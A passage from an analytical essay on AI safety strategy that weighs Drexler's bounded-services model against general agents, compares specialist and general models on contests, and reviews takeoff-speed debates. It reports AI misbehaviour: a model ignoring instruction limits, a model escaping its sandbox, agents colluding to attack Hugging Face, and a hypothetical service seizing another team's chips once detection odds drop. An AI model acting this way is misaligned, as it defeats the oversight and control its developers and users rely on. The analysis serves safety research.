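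Even harmless planning tools could make later agents more dangerous. *llms as a planning overhang* argues that language models used for planning are not themselves an existential threat but would accelerate progress once agents arrive. Since people will probably build agents anyway, the essay considers speeding up research on agents and slowing down planning tools, so that agents arrive before planning ability has grown too much. That policy is drastic for one based on a guess about the order of inventions, particularly as it would give people less time to prepare for agents.

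### What the service design changes

The design affects some dangers much more than others. Drexler himself warns of services that empower bad actors and of seductive or addictive products, as well as of dangerous agents. A well-behaved service may even make misuse easier, because it does what its client asks. It may also make power easier to concentrate, because someone who controls enough services could do without the employees or soldiers who might have refused an order. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, but this leaves open who they are and whether anyone can hold them to account.

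| Hazard | What the service design changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A bounded goal gives less reason to seek long-term power, and people can inspect plans before anyone acts on them | Training may not produce the intended goal, and users can connect services into an agent |
| Misuse | Providers can refuse jobs and monitor which services a client combines | A service that follows instructions can help a malicious client |
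| Concentrated power | People can keep strategic decisions and use competing services to check advice | A small group could control the services and need fewer people to cooperate |
| Speed | Products can wait for human approval while basic research continues | Research can still accelerate, and faster AI makes each human check relatively more expensive |

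## Whether specialised systems can keep up with general ones

A safer design is little use to the company if it cannot compete. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo sums up his doubts about Drexler's model as a dilemma. The safety of more powerful services is harder to ensure, but less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single general agent.

The dilemma is most serious when "powerful" means broadly capable. A chess program can beat any human but endangers no one, because it only chooses chess moves. If developers could cover most useful work with programs that each excel at one task, they would avoid the dilemma. That depends on whether the work can be divided this way and whether these specialised systems can keep up with general ones.

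### Division of labour

Drexler's case for specialists begins with human organisations. An organic chemist and a financial manager need little of each other's knowledge, so they can train separately and work in parallel, and their coordinator needs only part of what each knows. Drexler saw little benefit in merging such jobs in AI either, because a single network that did them all would need much the same divisions inside it, hidden from view.

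Separate components are also easier to test. Engineers can try out a vision component by itself and compare it with rival components on the same job. They can also use it in several products and replace it when a better one appears.

But errors can add up when services pass work to each other. Suppose the company splits a research job among ten services, each of which does its part correctly 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the whole job succeeds with probability

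0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Suppose a job takes ten steps, each done by a specialised service that succeeds 98 percent of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the job, the services get the whole job right about 82 percent of the time, so a general system that does so 85 percent of the time would be the better choice. If a check after each step found and fixed half of the errors, the services would succeed about 90 percent of the time. Specialists therefore do best where people or software can check the output of each step, such as a program that comes with tests.

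### Tasks that do not divide

Ngo thinks many complex tasks do not divide easily, and he gives the critique he was writing as an example. To write it, he needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

He accepts that a general system may have separate parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify or even understand them. People do not know the best way to divide up thinking, so a network that learns the whole task at once and finds its own divisions will usually do better. Calling any useful part of a network a service would not help either, because each lobe of the human brain would then be a service too, and the combination would be as unsafe as before.

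Drexler cites a translation system from 2017 that contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a managing component that chose several of them for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the experts came to specialise without anyone assigning them roles. Drexler takes this as evidence that labour divides naturally even in tasks that look indivisible. But the experts specialised in peculiar features of grammar and meaning. Such a division makes a network more efficient, but it doesn't give engineers a "planning" part or a "chemistry" part that they can test separately.

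Ngo's other argument is that people use the same mental abilities for most of their work. Suppose the company wants 100 services that all need to read and reason. Training this shared ability costs $10 million, and training each service for its own task costs another $1 million. Building every service from scratch would cost 100 × $11 million, or $1.1 billion. Training the shared ability once would cut the total to $110 million. Drexler's model allows for this saving because its services can share components. But a component that can read and reason well enough for 100 different jobs is already close to the general system Ngo has in mind.

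In 2019, Drexler doubted that anyone could train a single system for everything. He asked what inputs and what objective would suit conversation, driving and AI research together. He gave the example of a driving program that has learned only from roads and so has rarely seen a child chase a ball, which is common in playgrounds. He concluded that the program should draw on a separate component that understands people. Language models have since partly answered his question. They learned translation, programming and a good deal of medicine by predicting the next word in a huge range of text, though they did not learn to drive a car. The playground example now supports Ngo's side about as well as Drexler's, because a system that has learned from many settings is less likely to have such gaps.

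### Programming contests

Programming contests allow an unusually direct comparison of specialised and general systems, because one company built both. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three models. o1 is a general language model that reasons at length before it answers. o1-ioi is o1 with extra training in programming and a procedure that engineers designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. o3 is a later general model that does not use the procedure.

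o1-ioi took part in the 2024 IOI under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions for each. It wrote thousands of candidate programs and ran them on test inputs it had generated. The procedure then grouped the programs that gave the same outputs and ranked the groups to decide what to submit. o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it near the middle of the field. A random choice of 50 candidates would have scored 156 on average.

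OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems with the same limit on submissions. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, even though the engineers simply submitted the 50 of its 1,024 solutions that had used the most computing. During training, o3 had also learned to do some checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the two programs' answers.

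Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, suggest that the advantage from specialising can last only until the next general model. o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training and the procedure raised this by 541 points, to 2214, so specialising was clearly worthwhile for anyone who had only o1. o3 then reached 2724 without the procedure, 510 points higher. This does not show that general training is better in itself, because o3 was trained with far more computing power than o1, and a specialised o3 might have done better still.

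Developers have continued to build specialised systems. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a procedure much like o1-ioi's to bring gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a complete process for adapting Nemotron language models to programming contests, from collecting problems to refining answers during the contest. All these specialised systems are built from general models.

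Specialised systems still have room to improve on general models. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), GPT-5.2 reached the 99.9th percentile on Codeforces contests from the first half of 2025 but solved only 5.9 percent of the hard problems in one set from early 2025 and 23.1 percent of those in the next set.

### Mathematics, medicine and finance

In July 2024, two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but some other problems took up to three days.

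A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini reached gold-medal level with 35 points on the new problems. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it worked directly from the official wording and finished within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. DeepMind had given it extra training in theorem proving, a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach IMO problems, so it was not quite an off-the-shelf model.

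The specialised systems still had one advantage, because AlphaProof writes its proofs in a language called Lean, which lets a computer verify every step, whereas people had to grade Gemini's proofs. A result that software can check may be worth more to the company than a slightly better one that people have to check.

In May 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model with extra medical training, set a record on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4, a general model, had been public since March. That November, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4, without retraining, made 27 percent fewer errors on these questions than the best specialist method. For each exam question, software found similar practice questions and showed them to GPT-4 with explanations GPT-4 had written. The software then asked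 GPT-4 the exam question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and combined the results.

The method was not specific to medicine, and the researchers also applied it to exams in law, accounting and other subjects. They worked at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in GPT-4's developer, but they held back a fifth of the questions until the final test. The larger limitation is that multiple-choice exams cover only a small part of what doctors do.

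The results in finance were more mixed. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with two kinds of specialised model: BloombergGPT, a large language model trained partly on financial text, and models trained for a single task, most of them much smaller. The scores below are out of 100, and GPT-4's are its best for each task.

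| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Identifying how two named things are related | 46.9 | not tested | 56.3 |
| Answering a series of questions that need calculation | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

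The model specialised for finance as a whole lost to GPT-4 on most tasks, while small models trained for a single task beat GPT-4 on labelling tasks. But the small models' performance depended heavily on their training data. A model trained on similar financial documents scored 82.7 at finding names, while the same kind of model trained on general text scored only 17.2. General models have improved a great deal since 2023, so these scores don't show which kind of model is better now. The small models may still be cheaper for a company that needs to sort millions of headlines.

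### How long the specialists' lead lasted

The next table gives the month when a specialist system reached a given level and the month when developers reported that a general system had matched or passed it. It adds AlphaCode 2, a Google DeepMind programming system, and three fields where specialist systems have kept their lead for much longer.

| Level | Specialist | General system | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
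| 85th percentile on Codeforces | AlphaCode 2, December 2023 | o1, September 2024 | 9 months |
| 213 points at the 2024 IOI | o1-ioi, September 2024 | o3, February 2025 | 5 months |
| Silver medal at the IMO | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | 12 months |
| Best specialist score on US medical exam questions | Med-PaLM 2, May 2023 | GPT-4 with better prompts, November 2023 | 6 months |
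| BloombergGPT's score on financial sentiment | BloombergGPT, March 2023 | GPT-4, July 2023 | About 3 months |
| Protein structures close to laboratory accuracy | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | None known | Nearly 6 years so far |
| Ten-day weather forecasts better than the leading conventional ones | GraphCast, November 2023 | None known | Nearly 3 years so far |
| Beating the world chess champion | Deep Blue, May 1997 | None known | Over 29 years so far |

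"None known" means that, as of October 2026, no well-known result shows a general language model doing the job this well without running a specialist program. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, but the specialists' lead in these fields is easy to explain. A weather program works with measurements from all over the globe, and a chess program can examine millions of positions a second. A model learns little of either skill from text. Developers also have little reason to train a general model to replace a chess program that the model could run.

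The median of the five completed intervals is 6 months, but leaving out the fields where general systems have not caught up makes specialists look weaker than they are. With all eight rows, the median is about 10.5 months, midway between the fourth and fifth shortest intervals (9 and 12 months). Neither figure is a good forecast for another field, because these fields are not a random sample. Programming and mathematics are popular subjects for tests, and developers train general models hard on them because software can often score the answers. With a few more fields like weather forecasting in the table, the median would be several years.

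The intervals between specialised and general systems are also inexact. DeepMind was already trying a general, Gemini-based system on the 2024 IMO problems and described the results as very promising, so the interval in mathematics may have been shorter than a year. The IMO problems were different in 2025, and the Codeforces percentiles come from different sets of contests. In medicine, the six months were the time people took to find a good way to prompt a model they already had.

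More fundamentally, most of these specialists contain general models. Med-PaLM 2 and o1-ioi are general models with extra training, and AlphaProof combines a language model with the learning method behind AlphaZero. The completed rows are therefore better evidence of how quickly general models improved than of whether specialising helps. Specialising helped a lot when OpenAI did it to o1. A company could do this with every new general model and stay ahead most of the time, if each round of specialising took much less time than the wait for the next model.

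General systems also call on specialised tools. o1 can run the programs it writes, and a language model connected to AlphaFold can answer a question about a protein's shape that it could not answer alone. The customer may see a single general system, although a specialised one did the hardest part. Drexler expected broad systems to coordinate narrower ones, so this partly supports his view. But he also expected people to be able to see how the work was divided, and a general model that chooses its own tools decides much of that division itself.

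The rows on programming and mathematics matter most for the company because AI research relies on both. In these fields, a specialist that does not start from a recent general model has fallen behind within about a year. The system that does the company's AI research will therefore almost certainly be a general model or an adaptation of one, so the half of Ngo's dilemma that applies to the company is how to make powerful services safe.

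### Drexler's reassessment

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, but he acknowledged that he had not anticipated how the technology would develop. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general technology was translating, summarising documents, answering medical questions and writing code.

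He argued that this generality makes specialising easier. Developers can adapt a general model to a task with extra training or a prompt, and the adapted version is often cheaper and more reliable at that task. He also expected leading services to combine several models, with the most versatile ones interpreting what people want and directing the others.

The change weakened part of his case against general agents, his 2019 argument that putting every ability into a single agent would be more complicated than providing separate services. Language models showed how one system could have very broad abilities, and he conceded that this undercut his argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also wrote that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and he still expected people to build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would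 be more valuable or safer than a set of services.

This is a significant concession. If general agents are hard to build, developers have a practical reason to build services instead, whether or not they care about safety. That reason disappears once one general model can do the work of either. Whether the model has a bounded job or a standing goal then depends on how the company trains and instructs it and what the company lets it do. The safer choice is easy to make, but a rival could just as easily choose otherwise.

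Drexler noticed a further danger in language models. Because they are good at imitation, a model with no goals of its own could still play the part of an AI whose goal is to take over the world, if prompted to. A translation program of the kind he had imagined in 2019 could not do this.

### A general model in a narrow role

A general model that only translates documents for its clients is still a service, but whether it is as safe as a specialised translation program depends on what happens when the restriction fails. Someone who tricks the specialised program gets a bad translation, while someone who tricks the general model into ignoring its instructions may get an AI that can write software and plan an attack. Most general models are better at some of these tasks than others, but the work a client assigns to a model does not determine which ones it does well.

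How the company restricts the model therefore matters a great deal. Instructing the model to only translate does not change its abilities, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes ignored such limits in AISI's tests. Extra training on translation makes other behaviour less likely but may not remove the model's other abilities. Controls outside the model, such as a closed network, leave those abilities in place.

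A stronger method, which Drexler listed in 2019, is distillation. The company uses the general model's translations to train a much smaller model, then sells only the small one. The small model has less room for knowledge it does not need, so it should be far less able to do other things. It could still pick up unwanted traits through subliminal learning, and engineers would have to test what abilities remained. Distillation is also unsuitable for jobs that need the general model's breadth, such as AI research, which a model small enough to be harmless would probably do poorly.

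Ngo foresaw part of this problem in his comments on the 2019 report. He thought developers might produce general intelligence by training agents to act freely in simulated worlds. He argued that these agents would not be bounded in the way Drexler's model predicts, even if people used them as services. Today's language models learned mostly from text, which is a less worrying start, but developers now also train them to take actions in long tasks.

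Using one model in many roles also weakens the checks between services. Suppose a planner makes a hidden mistake in 5 percent of its jobs, and a critic built separately misses 20 percent of those mistakes. Then 1 percent of jobs go wrong unnoticed. A critic that is another copy of the planner may be blind to the same mistakes. If it misses 70 percent of them, that figure rises to 3.5 percent. Copies might also cooperate against the people using them, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

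Drexler recognised in 2019 that such checks depend on the systems really being different. He later suggested using training and prompts to make copies of a language model differ. This probably helps, and engineers can measure how much by planting known mistakes in plans and counting how many each critic misses. The company could also pay for a critic from another developer, though two models trained on much the same text may still make some of the same errors.

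The company could keep a general model for research and have it build narrow products, such as the hospital's scan reader, instead of using general models everywhere. These products would remain harmless even if a client misused them or an instruction failed. The company would then have far fewer general systems to guard. But one of them would be the AI researcher, which needs more computing power than almost any other service and has more expertise than most in how AI systems work.

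## Why the transition to general capability might be abrupt or gradual

People can use powerful AI services to prepare for general agents if the services arrive years earlier, but not if both arrive together. How much time they have depends partly on whether AI gets from narrow to general capability in many small steps or in one large one, which researchers have argued about since at least 2008.

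### What Drexler would do with the time

Drexler argues that even superintelligent agents with harmful goals would not necessarily be able to take over the world if people had already used services of similar ability to build defences.

Drexler would start with contests between AI systems, in which a red team designs attacks and a blue team designs defences. The simulations could favour the attackers in some ways, such as by assuming that a doubtful weapon works, while giving the defenders far more resources. The defenders could have a similar advantage in the real world if they started early enough. People would then install the best defences before any hostile agent existed. After that, they would monitor how much physical damage each untrusted group could do, and block threats early.

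He adds that an ability gives an agent power over the world only if others lack it. A system that can break into almost any computer is very dangerous if ordinary programmers wrote the software, but much less so if an equally capable system has already found and fixed the flaws.

Drexler calls this an abstract sketch, and he leaves open how rival governments would come to agree on it. Carrying it out could also take much longer than the design work. Suppose a service finds a flaw in hospital software within an hour and writes a repair the same day, but hospitals take six months to install it. If hostile agents with the same skill appear after four months, some hospitals are exposed for two months. Better AI would speed up writing the repair, which was already quick, but might do little to speed up installing it.

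### Whether agents have to come later

Dai did not see why there would be this period of preparation. As soon as services were good enough, someone could connect several of them into an agent, or use them to design one. Drexler thought there was little reason to build an agent, since services would be just as useful. Dai replied that the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would be reason enough for many people. He also pointed out that Drexler had argued only that services can come first, not that they will.

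Shah first suggested that Drexler would not expect such an agent to be much more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that ordinary policing would then be enough, so Drexler would not need a special plan. Shah's better answer was that long-term planning might require a further breakthrough. Training methods in 2019 produced systems that pursued results within a limited period, and it was unclear how to make one plan over very long periods. Dai asked why this breakthrough should come later than the others that comprehensive services would need. Shah shared Drexler's sense that it was harder but didn't really know why, and he accepted that the arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

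Later events count against Shah's answer. He had allowed that reinforcement learning in a very complex environment might produce a long-term planner, because planning was the way to succeed there. Developers have since done something similar by training language models, which already had broad knowledge, to carry out long tasks. The results include the OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Developers built these systems without needing a separate theory of long-term planning. Dai was also right that an agent would be easy to assemble from existing parts.

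Planning over days is still far from planning over years, so Shah may yet be right about the longest plans. But general agents are already on sale, while services cover only part of the work people do. Drexler's period of preparation has therefore not happened as he described. People can still prepare for agents more dangerous than today's, but attackers may have similar models, and the time available depends on how quickly those models improve.

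### Many small parts or a few large insights

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson expected general intelligence to require a large stock of tools and knowledge, which many groups would build and trade. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough, and that the group that found the last one could pull far ahead.

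If general intelligence consists of a thousand parts that each add a little, the group that finds the last one gains almost no advantage over its rivals. The transition could be abrupt if there are only five parts and they do little until they are all combined, because finding the fifth could then turn a weak system into a general one within a single project.

Language models give each side some support. One design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, now underlies systems that translate, program and do mathematics. Hanson had expected less generality, and Yudkowsky said in 2021 that events had gone further in his direction than he had predicted.

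But the transformer did not produce these abilities by itself. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that it accounts for about 23 percent of the improvement in algorithms since its publication. Many smaller improvements made up the rest. Researchers had also used the transformer's central mechanism, self-attention, in earlier work, and developers spent enormous sums on chips and data. A few ideas may explain why language models are so general, but making them as good as they are took many more. Several companies' models have also stayed close in capability to the best ones, as Hanson would have expected.

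### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky often points to the human brain as evidence for a sudden jump. He roughly estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the machinery of a human brain, but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who could make hand axes and outwit each other, and people with the same kind of brain later designed nuclear power stations. A fairly small change seems to have made humans capable in nearly every subject at once. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers could come across a similar change.

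The AI researcher Paul Christiano has replied that evolution is a poor guide here because it did not select for technology, which is partly why chimpanzees are bad engineers. Developers, by contrast, look for useful abilities all the time, so they would notice a system that was a tenth as useful as a human and build on it. Yudkowsky accepts that developers select for different things than evolution did, but answers that the human case still shows that a small change in design can have a very large effect.

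Ngo thinks culture explains part of the jump. Once people could pass on what they knew, each generation could start where the last had stopped. Human ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn from, so this began abruptly. AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning, and people can do whatever the systems cannot yet do, so the change should be smoother. Yudkowsky replied that if human history contained one unexpected threshold, the history of AI will probably contain others. For example, developers can run an AI system on a hundred times as many chips, whereas brains cannot grow at will or merge.

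The human case is good evidence that such thresholds can exist, but a single case does not show how often they occur. It is also hard to use it to estimate how many years the transition would take for AI. The roughly 10,000 years between early farming and building AI are short on an evolutionary timescale, but very long for a company testing a safety method.

### A slightly worse system comes first

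In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that the change would be gradual. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one. He expected that AI to be worth a lot of money already, so companies would use it, and the world would be changing fast by the time the better one arrived.

Christiano expects a gradual transition and has made a testable forecast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy has recently grown by 3 to 4 percent a year, a rate that doubles output in about 20 years. If Christiano is right, the world should therefore see several years of much faster growth before output doubles in a single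 year. But he gives a fast transition a probability of about one third.

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse system will exist but doubts that it will matter. He gives several reasons:

- A project can have most of the right ideas and very little of the effect. Yudkowsky knows of no cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin that had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.
- Law and bureaucracy can hold back the earlier system. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it can take years. An AI able to drive a car safely might be waiting for approval when a much more dangerous one arrives.
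- Some processes behave quite differently on either side of a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If every neutron leads to 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion.

He also thinks a threshold could affect how an AI behaves. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it does has a reason to wait, and a reason to act once it is sure it can hide everything. Similarly, for the service that considered taking another team's chips, doing so is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below about 8 percent. If the service gradually got better at hiding and the chance fell from 9 to 7 percent, it would go from never taking the chips to always taking them. An engineer who had watched it behave perfectly until then would have had no warning.

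Christiano argues against an abrupt transition. If a system can improve itself beyond recognition in a day, he argues, a system from years earlier could have done the same in a month and would already have transformed the world. He also disputes Yudkowsky's example of Go, in which DeepMind's AlphaGo seemed to come from nowhere. Christiano thinks progress jumped because a large company took over from individual programmers, and that such easy gains will be gone once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

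Yudkowsky replies that heavy spending on a field can still miss the part that matters. People spent a great deal on transport before 1903, but very little of that went to anything like the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

Christiano is more persuasive about abilities that customers pay for, because a company has a strong reason to sell a weaker version of an AI system first. His argument does much less to rule out sudden changes in conduct. Nobody buys an ability to deceive monitors, so a weaker version of that ability would not appear on the market first.

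### How often technologies have jumped

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the research project AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. The researchers collected possible examples from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, then chose something to measure, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, and looked for historical data. The magazine Discover reported that the project offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples.

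The researchers measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For example, suppose a machine's speed doubles every ten years, and a new model is 32 times as fast as the trend predicts. That is five doublings, or 50 years of progress at once. AI Impacts would call this a moderate jump because it is between 10 and 100 years. A large jump is more than 100 years.

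Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that AI Impacts studied 37 trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Another five clearly brought between 10 and 100 years. The most famous large jump is the invention of nuclear weapons, at about 6,000 years. Other famous inventions hardly appear among the jumps. For example, AI Impacts found that penicillin caused no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis. The speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic, however, jumped at least seven times, twice by more than a century.

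Large jumps therefore do happen, but rarely. They are probably even rarer than these figures suggest because, as AI Impacts (2015) explains, the researchers deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The project treats its result as a loose upper limit for similar technologies and warns that there are probably many minor errors. Jumps also seem less likely where many people are already working hard on improvements, as they are in AI.

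Still, the study is less reassuring about AI than it first appears, because it measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and AI progresses quickly. If some ability doubled every year, a thousandfold improvement overnight would count as only ten years of progress. A three-year jump would be too small to appear in the study, but it would ruin a plan that relied on having three years to test bounded services.

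A jump in one measurement can also have little effect on the world. The project's early list of large jumps included high-temperature superconductors, which researchers discovered from 1986 onwards. These have affected the world far less than nuclear weapons have.

### If one ingredient is missing

The case for an abrupt change looks different now that language models exist. Yudkowsky has guessed that superintelligence is "zero to two" breakthroughs away, each about as important as the transformer, and it matters a great deal whether any are needed at all.

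If general capability requires no new breakthrough, developers can reach it by improving their existing models. Each new model would do somewhat longer and harder jobs than the last, and successive models would progress from the level of an intern to that of an experienced researcher. Training these models takes huge data centres, which governments can find and regulate.

Current models may become excellent at many tasks without becoming general if they lack one ingredient, perhaps the ability to keep learning on the job. They resemble an employee who is always on the first day of work, with good qualifications and a folder of notes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks they are weak at inventing new concepts, learning them permanently and repeatedly building on them. He expects far superhuman AI to follow less than two years after researchers widely understand how to build a system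 that can do this.

The first system with the missing ingredient would also have all the abilities of current models. It would recall more facts than any person, work much faster and process far more text at once. A child takes twenty years to become an expert, but this system could be better than most experts on its first day. Regulators might have little warning, because the decisive step would be a researcher's idea rather than the construction of a data centre.

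The usual argument for a gradual transition is that the first version of a new idea rarely works well. Models that reason at length before answering are a recent example. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, released o1 in September 2024, and has improved on it in steps since. Developers also tend to try new methods on small models first. One participant in the debate, who expects mostly gradual progress, still gave about a 10 percent chance to a breakthrough that takes AI from much weaker to very powerful within a month. He gave about a 40 percent chance to a new approach, less than a year old, that makes progress much faster for a time.

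If general capability depends on one missing ingredient, the period between narrow and general capability might last ten years and then end within months, which would be particularly bad for anyone relying on it. Drexler expects developers to learn from simpler versions of a technology before they face the powerful ones, as they did from crashes of small aircraft before large ones. But if the last ingredient changes how the system learns, ten years of experience with frozen models could be a poor guide to it. For example, a company that had relied on wiping its AI researcher's memory after two days would need a new approach if the new system's main advantage came from keeping its memory.

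### Gradual progress can still be fast

Much of this debate confuses whether progress has sudden jumps with how long the whole transition takes. *davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only a little higher than the one next to it. Davidson's model has no jump, but he estimates that AI will go from doing 20 percent of human jobs to doing all of them in about three years, and he expects significantly superhuman AI within another year.

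Smooth growth in AI capability can produce a gradual or an abrupt transition, depending on the doubling time. Suppose AI can do jobs that take a person one hour, and a company is waiting for AI that can do jobs that take 160 hours, or about a month's work. Getting there takes a little over seven doublings. If the length of the jobs AI can do doubles once a year, the company waits more than seven years. If it doubles every four months, the wait is about two and a half years, and if it doubles every month, the wait is about seven months.

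The doubling time can also shrink. Christiano has described a future in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, its speed would double any number of times within a year. In practice, something would run short first, perhaps chips or electricity, and models of this process try to estimate when.

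Progress could also be abrupt but slow overall. In a single week, a breakthrough could double what AI can do, and progress might then stall for a decade. Companies would face a sudden jump and then have plenty of time to adjust.

Christiano calls his view "slow takeoff", but he means a transition of a few years. Bostrom had used "slow" for decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes, hours or days. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute have said that the first general AI would save or destroy the world within five years. The two camps are therefore closer on the number of years than their labels suggest. They disagree much more about whether weaker AI will have transformed the world before dangerous AI arrives.

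If the company needs a fixed amount of time to test its bounded AI researcher, the speed of the transition matters more than its smoothness, but smoothness matters more if the company wants to predict the next system from the last. The company would like both enough time and reliable predictions. In a smooth and rapid transition, it could predict the next system well but would have very little time to act on those predictions.

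### Predictions and events from 2020 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated these questions at length in 2021, so readers can compare their views with what followed. Some of their predictions were vague, and Yudkowsky thought the path to general AI was mostly unpredictable.

| What happened | Gradual view | Abrupt view |
|---|---|---|
| General AI systems earned billions of dollars while people still did most work | Clearly expected | Allowed, but not expected |
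| Coding assistants went from barely useful to very useful through many versions | Clearly expected | No firm prediction |
| One method spread across language, programming and mathematics | Expected by Christiano, but not by Hanson | Expected |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Christiano gave it about 8% | Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% |
| World output kept growing at roughly its usual rate | Allowed so far, but a boom must come later | Expected until the very end |

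The first two rows favour Christiano. In 2021, he called the latest coding assistant almost useless and predicted steady improvement, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and doubling annually, which would put it below $320 million after five years. By late 2025, Anthropic reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Christiano was right that useful products would come first and improve step by step, but he greatly underestimated how fast their revenue would grow.

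In 2023, a supporter of the gradual view tried to calculate how strongly such revenue supports that view. Suppose the abrupt view allows AI to earn anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year before the decisive change, with equal probability for each factor of ten. Revenue has already passed $10 billion, which rules out three of the six factors of ten in that range. If the gradual view predicted this revenue with near certainty, the evidence favours it by two to one, and someone who started at even odds should now give it a probability of two thirds.

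Byrnes objected that he had made no such prediction. His view concerns a kind of AI that does not exist yet, and he thinks it implies nothing about how much money language models will earn. On his view, they could become as important as the internet and then stop improving. This defence is fair up to a point, but if language models transform the world first, the transition will have been gradual whatever Byrnes's kind of AI does later. His view therefore requires a limit on what language models can do, and it becomes less likely as they approach that limit.

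The mathematics result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, since he gave it at least twice the probability Christiano did. It is better evidence of fast progress than of a sudden jump, because AI had come within one point of a gold medal the year before. Christiano also expected competition to reduce Nvidia's very large profit margin on AI chips, but Nvidia has kept it. This is weak evidence against his wider assumption that investors quickly close any large lead.

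In 2021, Yudkowsky thought it would be quite strange to spend a long time with AI that could hold humanlike conversations and run its own company but was not much good at science. Language models were holding such conversations by 2023 and started contributing to new mathematical proofs about three years later. They still cannot run most companies unaided, so the situation he described has not quite arisen. But AI has taken several years to move through the range of human ability, which is awkward for his view.

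Economic output does not yet show whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right. Christiano's forecast fails only if output doubles in a single year, or AI causes a catastrophe, before a four-year doubling is complete. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until a sudden end, so every year of ordinary growth fits his view, and nearly every such year also fits Christiano's.

Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how people would respond to warnings. Drexler and Christiano both expected smaller surprises to come before larger ones, and Drexler expected developers to be alert to them. Yudkowsky expected people to see the warnings and carry on. The Hugging Face attack partly supports both views, because OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' messages two weeks earlier and let them continue.

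## Models of AI speeding up AI research, and the durations they give

When AI does AI research, better AI gets more research done, so the next improvement comes sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. Economists already had equations for this because improvements in farming and computer chips also get harder to find. Several groups have used such equations to estimate the time between narrow and general AI, and how fast AI will improve after that.

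### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much work AI can do on a given number of chips, and let R be the amount of research effort. In the basic model, software improves at a proportional rate of

A^(−β) × R^λ,

leaving out a constant that sets the units. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the software level halves the rate of progress unless research effort rises. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work.

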